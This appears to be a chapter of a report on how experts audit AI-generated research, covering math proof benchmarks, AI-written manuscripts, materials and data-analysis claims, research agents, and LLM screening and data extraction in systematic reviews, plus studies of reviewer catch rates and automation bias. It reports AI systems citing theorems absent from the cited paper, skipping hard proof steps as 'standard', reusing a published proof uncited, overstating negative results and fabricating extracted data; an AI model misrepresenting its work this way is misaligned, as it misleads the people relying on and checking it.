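First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids much of the difficulty with old results by using problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. The project released its first ten questions in February 2026 (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could try them, and nobody formally graded the answers, but the second set had a proper marking scheme.

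Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten new problems to four AI systems, one from OpenAI and three that university teams had built on commercial models. One system failed to answer one problem, which left 39 solutions. In June, two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The 17 solutions that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions passed, which is 44 percent of the total.

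A proof could pass with mathematical errors if the referees considered them minor, meaning that they would trust a specialist to fix them without a second review. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written or referenced. Three passing solutions to a geometry problem closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them didn't cite his paper at all, though they reused even the letters he uses to label his figures. The mathematics was right, but a journal would have treated this as plagiarism.

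Many of the failures looked sound at first. The systems often worked through routine steps in detail and then skipped the hard one, saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or from a paper that didn't contain it. In one case the system quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, which made the rest of the proof trivial. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

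Another solution, to a problem about random processes, relied on a published result that holds for almost every starting point. The system used it as though it held for every starting point, but the whole difficulty of the problem was getting from "almost every" to "every". The editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. In another case, a system proved a weaker theorem than the one requested. The referees rejected the proof because it made no progress on the actual problem.

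The 44 percent isn't a general success rate for AI proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues had tried the candidate problems on several strong models beforehand, and none could solve any of the final ten within 30 minutes. More proofs would presumably have passed if the problems had been easier.

It is also an average over very different systems. The best passed six problems and the worst only one, though its developers reported that technical faults had corrupted part of the run.

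### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. An unreleased model wrote most of the manuscripts. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The results include claims about some of the best-known questions in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on the release, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings.

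OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which relays reporting by Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing Scientific American. If OpenAI's staff found the error within a day, they could probably have found it before publication.

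The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because some of the revisions may have been slight and nobody has reported a full expert review of the other 705. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that software has checked proofs of about 42 percent of the main results, and Sutherland is mainly worried about the rest.

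For First Proof, about 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or roughly one and a half expert days per solution. At that rate, fully reviewing the 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days, more than four years of work for one person, and they span too many fields for one person to review them all. OpenAI's model needed far less time, with the average result taking the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, according to the company.

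Poor writing makes the review harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was kinder, telling reporters that the papers he had looked at were better at citing other people's work.

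A proof that an expert can't follow may still be correct, but if nobody can follow it, nobody can build on it until someone rewrites the manuscript. Checking a proof by computer helps with correctness, although, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *From Solvers to Research*, the software may have checked a different statement from the one the mathematician had in mind.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve, so that other mathematicians can see where the model is weak. At present, readers see results that the company selected, and they can learn little from the number of attempts about which kinds of problem the model fails on.

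### New materials and data analysis

Laboratory science has had a similar dispute over novelty. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials out of 58 it had attempted in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data the following year and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the laboratory had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known.

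The A-Lab identified its products by X-raying each powder and having software compare the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target material. The expected materials were perfectly ordered, with each element in its own place in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same places at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists have known for years. The patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can be so similar that the software accepts the wrong one, whereas a crystallographer would know to consider the disordered version.

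Most audits judge a result as a whole, but a report can contain many claims of varying quality. In 2025, Mitchener and colleagues introduced Kosmos, a system that analyses data and reads papers for hours before writing a scientific report. They had specialists grade 102 statements from three of its reports, and the specialists judged 79 percent of them accurate. They judged about 85 percent of the statements based on data analysis accurate, and 82 percent of those taken from the literature, but only 58 percent of those that interpreted the findings.

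Scientists are likely to care most about the interpretation, which is also the hardest part to check. Someone can rerun an analysis or read a cited paper, but to judge whether two findings together support a new explanation, they have to know what other explanations are possible. The difference between the three figures could be partly due to chance, since the interpretive statements were the smallest group. Still, it makes sense for a scientist with limited time to check those statements first.

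### Asking the people who already know the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding of these tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on their own, the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper, who had already spent months on the same question, then led the review of the agent's paper, scoring it as they would a conference submission.

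Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and run hundreds of experiments without help. They had started with ideas much like those of the human authors. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and wrote up the negative results as though they were conclusive.

One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model learned from. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the original author who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The tests may have been sound, but they addressed a much narrower question than the one he had asked.

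Software reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The human experts knew which objections mattered, but the program listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers poor enough that bias is unlikely to have changed the outcome. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Still, two research questions are very few, and both called for originality. Agents may do better on routine projects, which make up much of research.

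### How far to trust the audits

Audits often begin with suspicion, so their error rates don't represent machine-made science in general. De Crécy-Lagard looked into the enzyme paper because it included a protein she had studied. If Kim's team had tested three other proteins, she might never have noticed. Nobody knows how many similar papers would fail the same inspection, or how many would pass and go unmentioned. Her team did check every label in the enzyme paper, not just the doubtful ones, so the 54 percent figure fairly describes that paper. First Proof and Kirgis and colleagues avoided this selection bias by choosing their questions before the AI had answered them.

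Audits also tend to come late. The enzyme labels appeared in 2023, and the journal published the audit in 2025. Thomas warns that wrong functions end up in databases such as UniProt, where other programs may learn from them. Auditing brings little reward. She notes that the original paper had about 22,000 views and was in the top 5 percent of research for online attention, while the audit, then a preprint, received a fraction of that attention.

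Nobody has checked the experts' own judgments in the same way. The enzyme specialists don't report that a second team graded the labels independently, and their count of repeated labels changed from 148 in the preprint, the figure Thomas gives, to 126 in the journal version. The First Proof referees initially disagreed about whether one solution needed major revisions or should be rejected. The disputed step was probably true but had no published proof, and the referees spent a long time working out how a proof might go. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, disagree too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments there in which two committees reviewed the same papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

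If all the referees overlook the same false step, no disagreement reveals it, so the solution counts as correct and the published error rate is too low. Similarly, a rediscovery that nobody recognises counts as new, as one of the Erdős solutions did for a week.

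## Human checks on machine-read research literature

A team doing a systematic review can have the same papers read by software alone, by software with a human check, and by people alone, then count the errors from each method. Farm advice and most audits of AI discoveries lack this comparison. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the last two methods on 9,341 pieces of data. When a person checked the AI's work, 9.0 percent of the data were wrong, compared with 11.0 percent when people did everything.

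Errors are also easier to confirm here than on a farm, because two graders who disagree about how many patients a trial had can usually check the paper. But the reference standard in these studies comes from people, who make mistakes too. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a review of time pressure in software teams for which both human screeners missed a study on exactly that subject, while two language models identified it. If the human decisions had been kept as the reference standard, the models' correct decisions would have been counted as errors.

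### Precision, recall and F1

Reviewers mostly use AI for screening and data extraction. Screening means deciding which papers found by a search belong in the review. Data extraction means copying the facts the review needs, such as the number of plots and the average yield, from each paper into a table.

Suppose a search finds 1,000 papers, of which 100 belong in the review. The software keeps 120, and 90 of those belong. Its precision is the share of the kept papers that belong, 90 of 120 or 75 percent. Its recall is the share of the relevant papers that it kept, 90 of 100 or 90 percent. F1 combines the two:

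F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so software can't get a high score by keeping every paper. If it kept all 1,000 papers, its recall would be 100 percent and its precision 10 percent, for an F1 of 0.18.

The software made only 40 wrong decisions in 1,000, an error rate of 4 percent, but its F1 was 0.82. The error rate takes into account 870 correct rejections, many of them easy, which F1 leaves out.

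F1 also gives equal weight to wrongly kept and wrongly rejected papers. In screening, wrongly rejecting a paper is usually worse, because someone will read the 30 extra papers later and drop them, but probably nobody will look at the 10 lost ones again. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, found both errors in a review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer. The AI accepted 251 abstracts and staff threw out 192 of them, which took time but did no other harm. The review also missed four eligible abstracts because the AI had not included them, even though a person had screened every abstract as well.

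### Breaking ties over soybean papers

In *A human in the loop approach to applying large language models*, Mourtzinis, Silva and colleagues (2025) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison used software and specialists together to turn published research into a soybean management plan. They began by searching for American soybean studies published between 2015 and 2025, then removed 92 off-topic articles by hand, leaving 898.

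Four language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and versions of DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3) read each article and assessed it on six criteria, such as whether it reported yields. The majority answer stood, and a specialist from the team settled any two-two tie that affected whether the article stayed in. Specialists also judged a random 20 percent of the articles, about 180, to provide the reference standard.

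| Criterion | F1, weakest model | F1, best model | F1, vote with specialist tie-breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary study | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| About soybean | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reports yield data | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Took place in the US | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Field study | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Not a greenhouse study | 0.43 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| All criteria combined | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

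The largest gain by far was on the greenhouse question. On three of the other criteria, the best single model was within 0.01 of the combined method.

A vote among the four models can be more accurate than any one of them, because when one model misreads an article, the other three can outvote it. The specialists therefore don't deserve all the credit for the results. Mourtzinis and colleagues don't report how many ties there were or give a score for the vote without specialists, for example with ties settled at random. Their results are good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but they don't show how much the specialists added or how many hours they spent.

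The paper calls both the team members who broke the ties and the people who set the reference standard "experts", without saying whether they were the same individuals. If one person did both, that person's tie-breaks would be counted as correct almost by definition. This uncertainty matters most for the perfect score on greenhouse studies. The criteria are fairly factual, so a different specialist would probably have given the same answer nearly every time, but having an outsider judge the 180 articles would have removed the doubt.

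The specialists reviewed only ties, so if three models misread an article in the same way, their wrong answer stood. If the specialists settled every tie correctly, all the errors that kept the combined score below 1.00 were shared misreadings.

### A better-screened plan that scored lower

The team then wrote ten questions that a farmer or agronomist might ask, and the GPT and Gemini models searched the selected papers for answers. A paper counted as relevant to a question only if both models found something in it, and specialists reviewed any conflicting answers. According to the UW-Madison Data Science Institute's *Applying large language models for farm management insight*, a language model wrote the final plan from the findings that passed these checks. Neither account mentions a specialist editing the plan.

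Forty-four soybean specialists rated this plan and four others that AI systems had produced without the team's help. Overall, 68 percent of them rated the team's plan good or excellent, compared with 79 percent for the plan from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report on its own. OpenAI's equivalent got 69 percent, the farming chatbot Crop Wizard 66 percent and Perplexity 57 percent.

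The gap between 68 and 79 percent is about five raters, so it could be chance. The gap in completeness is about 12 raters (55 percent for the team's plan and 82 percent for Gemini's), so it is less likely to be chance. The team's plan also scored lower for correctness (77 against 88 percent) and got the most "poor" ratings for practicality.

The main reason is probably that the specialists had checked which papers were included, while the raters objected to what those papers didn't cover. Most of the ten questions concerned pests, diseases, planting and tillage, and none asked directly about fertiliser, variety choice or harvest. Mourtzinis and colleagues mention crop marketing as another gap. More accurate screening couldn't have filled it, because papers had to report yields from a field experiment, and a study of soybean prices wouldn't have done so. They add that most published trials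 take place on research stations, where conditions differ from those on commercial farms.

They also point out that the plans covered the whole country, although the best planting date in the north-central states would be wrong further east. That may explain why no plan pleased everyone, but not why Gemini's did better, since all five systems had the same instruction.

Gemini Deep Research also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than the two that read the papers for the team, and could search beyond a fixed set of articles. So the result doesn't show that expert checking made a plan worse. Testing that would require comparing a plan with a version of it that a specialist had corrected.

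A high rating isn't proof of safe advice either. WSMB's *Grower participation in LLM research study requested* (2025), a notice recruiting raters, gave the survey's length as about 30 minutes. A rater who read all five plans in that time had at most six minutes for each, which is enough to notice a missing subject but hardly enough to check every fungicide recommendation. An hour of a specialist's time would probably have improved this plan more if spent editing the draft than deciding which studies took place in a greenhouse.

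### Extraction by software alone

For data extraction, most studies still measure only the base error rate. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues ran an AI tool on papers that a separate team had already reviewed by hand. On average, the tool extracted 72.9 percent of a paper's data correctly, ranging from 58 to 88 percent. Another 13.4 percent were incorrect, 7.9 percent were missing and 5.3 percent were incomplete, so it left things out about as often as it got them wrong, but it did not invent any data. Errors were most common for costs, where about a quarter of entries were incorrect, perhaps because papers report costs in different ways.

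A person found these errors by comparing each entry with the finished table from the earlier review. Someone checking a new review has only the papers to compare against, and may well find fewer errors.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT or the AI research assistant Elicit could replace one of the two people who normally extract the same data independently. Each tool made 90 extractions from 30 articles. Of the 180 extractions, 156 were complete and correct, 17 left something out, and 7 (4 percent) contained "confabulations", the paper's term for errors that included numbers found nowhere in the article and real numbers under the wrong label.

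The reported F1 scores, 92 percent for Elicit and 90 percent for ChatGPT, are slightly high because an extraction with one missing data point counted as a success. Elicit's extractions were both complete and correct 89 percent of the time, and ChatGPT's were 84 percent of the time.

At least one of the two tools erred on 20 of the 90 items, but they made the same error on only one item. A reviewer who checked only the items where the tools disagreed would therefore have seen 19 of those 20 items.

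Newer models may differ less in what they get wrong. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fill in 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct in 315 fields (82 percent). The paper's headline figure is that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1 percent of fields, but the counts in its results table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3 percent.

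The models gave the same answer in 342 fields, so at least 27 of their shared answers were incomplete. A reviewer who resolved only the disagreements would miss these. Many may have been trivial, since the grading was strict and a count without its percentage was marked only partly correct. The grader was a trainee surgeon who had also finalised the reference answers.

The mix of errors depends on the material. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, tested an in-house system at the UK Health Security Agency on 173 fields from trials, surveys, interviews and modelling studies. Major errors affected 21 percent of the fields, while data were fully missing from only 5 percent. Reviewers accepted 92 percent of the system's statements of a study's objective but only half of its lists of outcomes. The system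 ran on Llama 3, a 2024 model. Outcomes were hard for other models of that period too. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that the best model tested on sepsis trials made errors in one in five outcome cells.

### Extraction with a human check

Gartlehner and colleagues tested the arrangement that reviewers are most likely to use, in which AI extracts the data and a person verifies them. In six ongoing reviews, one of three Claude models extracted the data from each study for a person to verify, while other people extracted the same data in the conventional way. Adjudicators compared the results without knowing which method had produced each one.

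The checked AI data had fewer errors overall, but major errors, which could lead to a false conclusion, were about as common with AI (2.5 percent) as without it (2.7 percent). The table's figures come from *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk on the same study (Gartlehner, 2025).

| Type of error | AI with human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
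| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Fabrication was the only type of error that was more common with AI, and the person checking missed some of it. People working alone also entered a few figures that had no basis in the paper.

This is good evidence that checked AI extraction can match human extraction, but all these figures are error rates after checking. Gartlehner and colleagues don't say how many errors Claude made before the check, so the checkers' catch rate is unknown. It can't be estimated from an earlier test that Gartlehner describes, in which Claude worked alone and made six errors in 160 items, or 4 percent. That rate is lower than the one that remained after checking in the larger study, presumably because ten published trials with 16 standard items each were much easier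 than six live reviews.

Both error rates may also be slightly too low. The adjudicators went back to the original papers when the two methods disagreed, which happened for about 23 percent of the items. If both methods missed the same number in a paper, the omission might have gone unnoticed.

Gartlehner cites several studies of human-only extraction, with error rates of 34 to 36 percent for one person working alone, 16 to 24 percent when a second person verifies the work, and 14 to 16 percent when two people extract independently. The studies used different definitions, but their results suggest that a second reader removes roughly a third to a half of a colleague's errors. They did not test whether people are as good at catching a machine's errors.

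*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a protocol posted in June 2026, describes a plan for a similar comparison on 100 trials with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team also intends to grade some of the model's output from before the human check, which could help show how many errors the checkers catch.

### How much time a check saves

In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, AI with a human check took a median of 84 minutes per paper, compared with 125 for people alone. Saving 41 minutes per paper would save about 41 hours, or a working week, on a review of 60 typical papers. AI with a human check still took two thirds as long as doing the work by hand, so a team that allows only a few minutes per paper isn't planning the same kind of check.

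The time saved varied from review to review. One review, on pain relief after heart and chest surgery, took longer with AI, at 85 minutes per paper instead of 60. It was the fastest of the six without AI, so there was less time to save. The researchers also found it hard to track time consistently.

Other studies are smaller. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction took under 14 minutes per study, including human review, which was 22 minutes faster than extraction by hand. In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, the average time was 27.5 minutes with AI help and 34.5 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 100 percent with and without AI, but that covers only 20 extracted items. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with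 large language models* reports that, in a test with two participants, AI help cut screening time by 44 percent and improved recall.

Reports of much larger time savings usually leave out the time needed to check the AI's work. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* compares three and a half hours of extraction by AI with 32 hours by hand. The manual figure covers two independent extractions, while the AI figure covers only one, which was 92 percent accurate and which someone still had to verify.

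None of these studies tested whether checkers given more time found more errors. A 14-minute review could be quick because the table was short or because the reviewer didn't look very hard.

### Wrong values and missing ones

A reviewer can check a number against the right table in the paper, which takes seconds if the software cites the passage it used. For an entry marked "not reported", the reviewer has to search the whole paper. If the software skipped a treatment group, there may be no entry to check.

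*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) surveys research on software flaws. A language model drafted a record of each paper and the researchers verified it, changing at least one field in 31 of 68 records. Quotations from the papers supported many of the values, but a quotation can't show that a paper doesn't report something, so the researchers ran targeted searches for those entries.

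A model may also invent a value that a paper doesn't report. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that 5.2 percent of the model's answers were completely false, and that false answers were more common when the source paper didn't contain the information.

In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, missed data made up about 60 percent of the errors that remained after the human check. The tables contained only 89.4 percent of the data they should have, but 99.2 percent of the data they did contain were correct. These results may mean that checkers catch wrong values but overlook omissions.

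The data don't quite prove that, because omissions are often the most common error before anyone checks. They made up 17 of the 24 faulty extractions that Helms Andersen and colleagues found, and about half of the 164 AI mistakes in the metabolic phenotyping study. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) likewise reports high precision and poor recall for every model tested. If checkers caught wrong values and omissions at the same rate, omissions would still be the most common error left. Checkers probably catch a smaller share of omissions, because finding them takes much more searching, but showing this would require counting each kind of error before and after the same check.

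Better instructions can prevent some omissions. In that benchmark, task-specific prompts raised recall by up to 15 percent. A second program may help less, since *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found that automated reviewers also struggled with omissions.

A second independent extraction is probably the best way to find missing information, because people and software leave out different things. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* found that Elicit added correct information that the person had omitted in 29.3 percent of comparisons, and lacked important information that the person had included in 45.7 percent. The two contradicted each other in only 4.3 percent. A reviewer can compare the two tables and check the source wherever only one has a value.

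Helms Andersen and colleagues recommend that a person and an AI tool extract the data separately and that a second person settle the differences. This still requires a full extraction by hand, so it saves much less time than having a person check the AI's entries. A team could reserve this method for the results that decide the review's conclusion and check the AI's other entries against the paper.

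## How many errors expert reviewers miss

When researchers planted nine major errors in a research paper, reviewers for a leading medical journal found about three of them. Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion from what they took to be an AI system gave the right answer only 20 to 46 percent of the time. Both figures come from medicine, so they are indirect evidence about agronomists and laboratory scientists. But unlike the farm records and the literature studies, they measure what reviewers catch.

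### Why someone has to know the errors beforehand

A catch rate requires a count of all the errors, including those the reviewer missed. Neither the officers' log in Ghana nor the data extraction study by Gartlehner and colleagues provides that count.

Researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer misses with a planted-error test, in which they insert known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. The test is fairly cheap, but the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. An agronomist who spots every tenfold overdose might still miss advice to treat sesame with a product that kills it.

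The other way to measure missed errors is to check the reviewer's decisions against an independent reference standard. This covers the errors a machine actually makes, but it requires a second expert judgement on every answer, and any mistakes in the standard distort the result.

Everyday use is a poor way to measure how many errors experts miss. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not count the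 sepsis cases that triggered no alert.

### Errors planted in journal papers

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish and added eight errors. They sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found two of the errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

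A similar test at the Annals of Emergency Medicine used a manuscript with 10 major errors, and reviewers missed two thirds of them. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites the test's finding that 68 percent of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger experiment with about 600 BMJ reviewers. They disguised three published trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. After everyone reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third paper about six months after that.

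Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 percent, before any training. On the second paper, the untrained group found 2.13, the home-study group 3.14 and the workshop group 2.96. Reviewers who attended the full-day workshop thus found less than one more error per paper than the untrained group. Reviews in this trial took an average of nearly two hours, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, so haste doesn't explain the low numbers.

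The benefit of training had probably shrunk by the third paper but not disappeared, although Schroter and colleagues concluded that it had gone. The trained groups still found 3.37 and 3.18 errors, compared with 2.71 in the untrained group, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* puts the gain at 0.55 errors, with a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.90, apparently using this third paper. It rates the evidence for this estimate, which comes from one trial, as low-certainty.

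Reviewers were much better at rejecting a bad paper than at listing its faults. In the untrained group, 76 percent recommended rejecting the second paper, although reviewers found on average fewer than a quarter of its major errors. Some probably stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it, so the average understates what they could have found. But a spray plan may contain only one serious error. If a technician had missed the fomesafen in Wu's plan, he might have had no other reason to reject it.

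Reviewers noticed biased randomisation (an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments) more often than any other planted error. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the context of a study.

*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study that used an independent standard and found an even lower figure. Reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Many such deficiencies are omissions, so the result fits the suspicion that people checking extracted data miss omissions more often than wrong values, though it comes from a different task.

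### The machine's answer as a starting point

An expert who checks AI advice has already seen the suggested answer, which can influence what the expert looks for. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first answer and move too little from it, even when the evidence points elsewhere. In automation bias, people also trust the software that gave the answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks something because the software gave no prompt.

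Wrong advice from AI may be no more misleading than wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

In the best-known test of commission errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what doctors do next. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, much as a year of plausible answers did for Wu. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

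A July 2026 study tested omission errors by having ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and raised a false alarm in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured how often readers still rated a brain scan unremarkable when an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Nine readers each looked at 20 cases twice, once with the AI's marks and once without.

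*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

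| Test and readers | Correct without AI | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram categories, inexperienced | not tested | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammogram categories, moderately experienced | not tested | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammogram categories, very experienced | not tested | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Cancers the AI missed, screening readers (median) | 71% | does not apply | 39% |
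| False aneurysm alarms, inexperienced | 63.3% | does not apply | 23.3% |
| False aneurysm alarms, moderately experienced | 60.0% | does not apply | 46.7% |
| False aneurysm alarms, very experienced | 63.3% | does not apply | 63.3% |
| Written cases, AI-trained physicians (average score) | not tested | 84.9% | 73.3%, with three of six cases wrong |

The figures for missed cancers come closest to isolating the AI's effect, because the same readers saw the same cases with and without it. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers caught 71 percent on their own but only 39 percent with the AI. A service that estimated its catch rate from its experts' unaided performance would have set it far too high. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not flagged them.

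The mammogram-category experiment has no such comparison. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to categorise, so the suggestions don't necessarily account for the whole drop. The readers also gave a wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. If these error rates held across all 40 test mammograms, an inexperienced reader would have got about 15 categories wrong and a very experienced reader between 11 and 12, compared with 12 for someone who accepted every suggestion. The choice between neighbouring categories can be a matter of judgement, so not all of these would be serious mistakes.

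The physicians' average scores appear to cover all six cases, but only three had flawed advice, so the averages understate its effect. If those three account for the whole 11.6-point difference, scores on them fell by about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been even larger among those who read the flawed advice. Because all the participants had taken the AI course, the trial shows that such training doesn't make physicians immune to flawed advice, but it can't show whether the training helps.

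Experience helped in both experiments that reported it. Very experienced aneurysm readers weren't misled by the false alarms, but very experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong. Both groups were small. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports five very experienced mammogram readers, and the aneurysm experiment apparently had three. It would be unwise to assume that a senior agronomist is safe from the same mistake.

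How far these results apply to farming depends on how easily the expert can check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. An agronomist who checks the register can find out in a minute or so whether fomesafen is registered for sesame, and so may do considerably better than these radiologists, who couldn't look up what a shadow on a mammogram was. But deciding from a photograph whether a leaf has rust or a nutrient deficiency is much more like reading a scan.

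### When two are worse than one

If experts follow some wrong advice and reject some right advice, an expert with AI may do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual scores vary.

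People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person produced worse results than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both.

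| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

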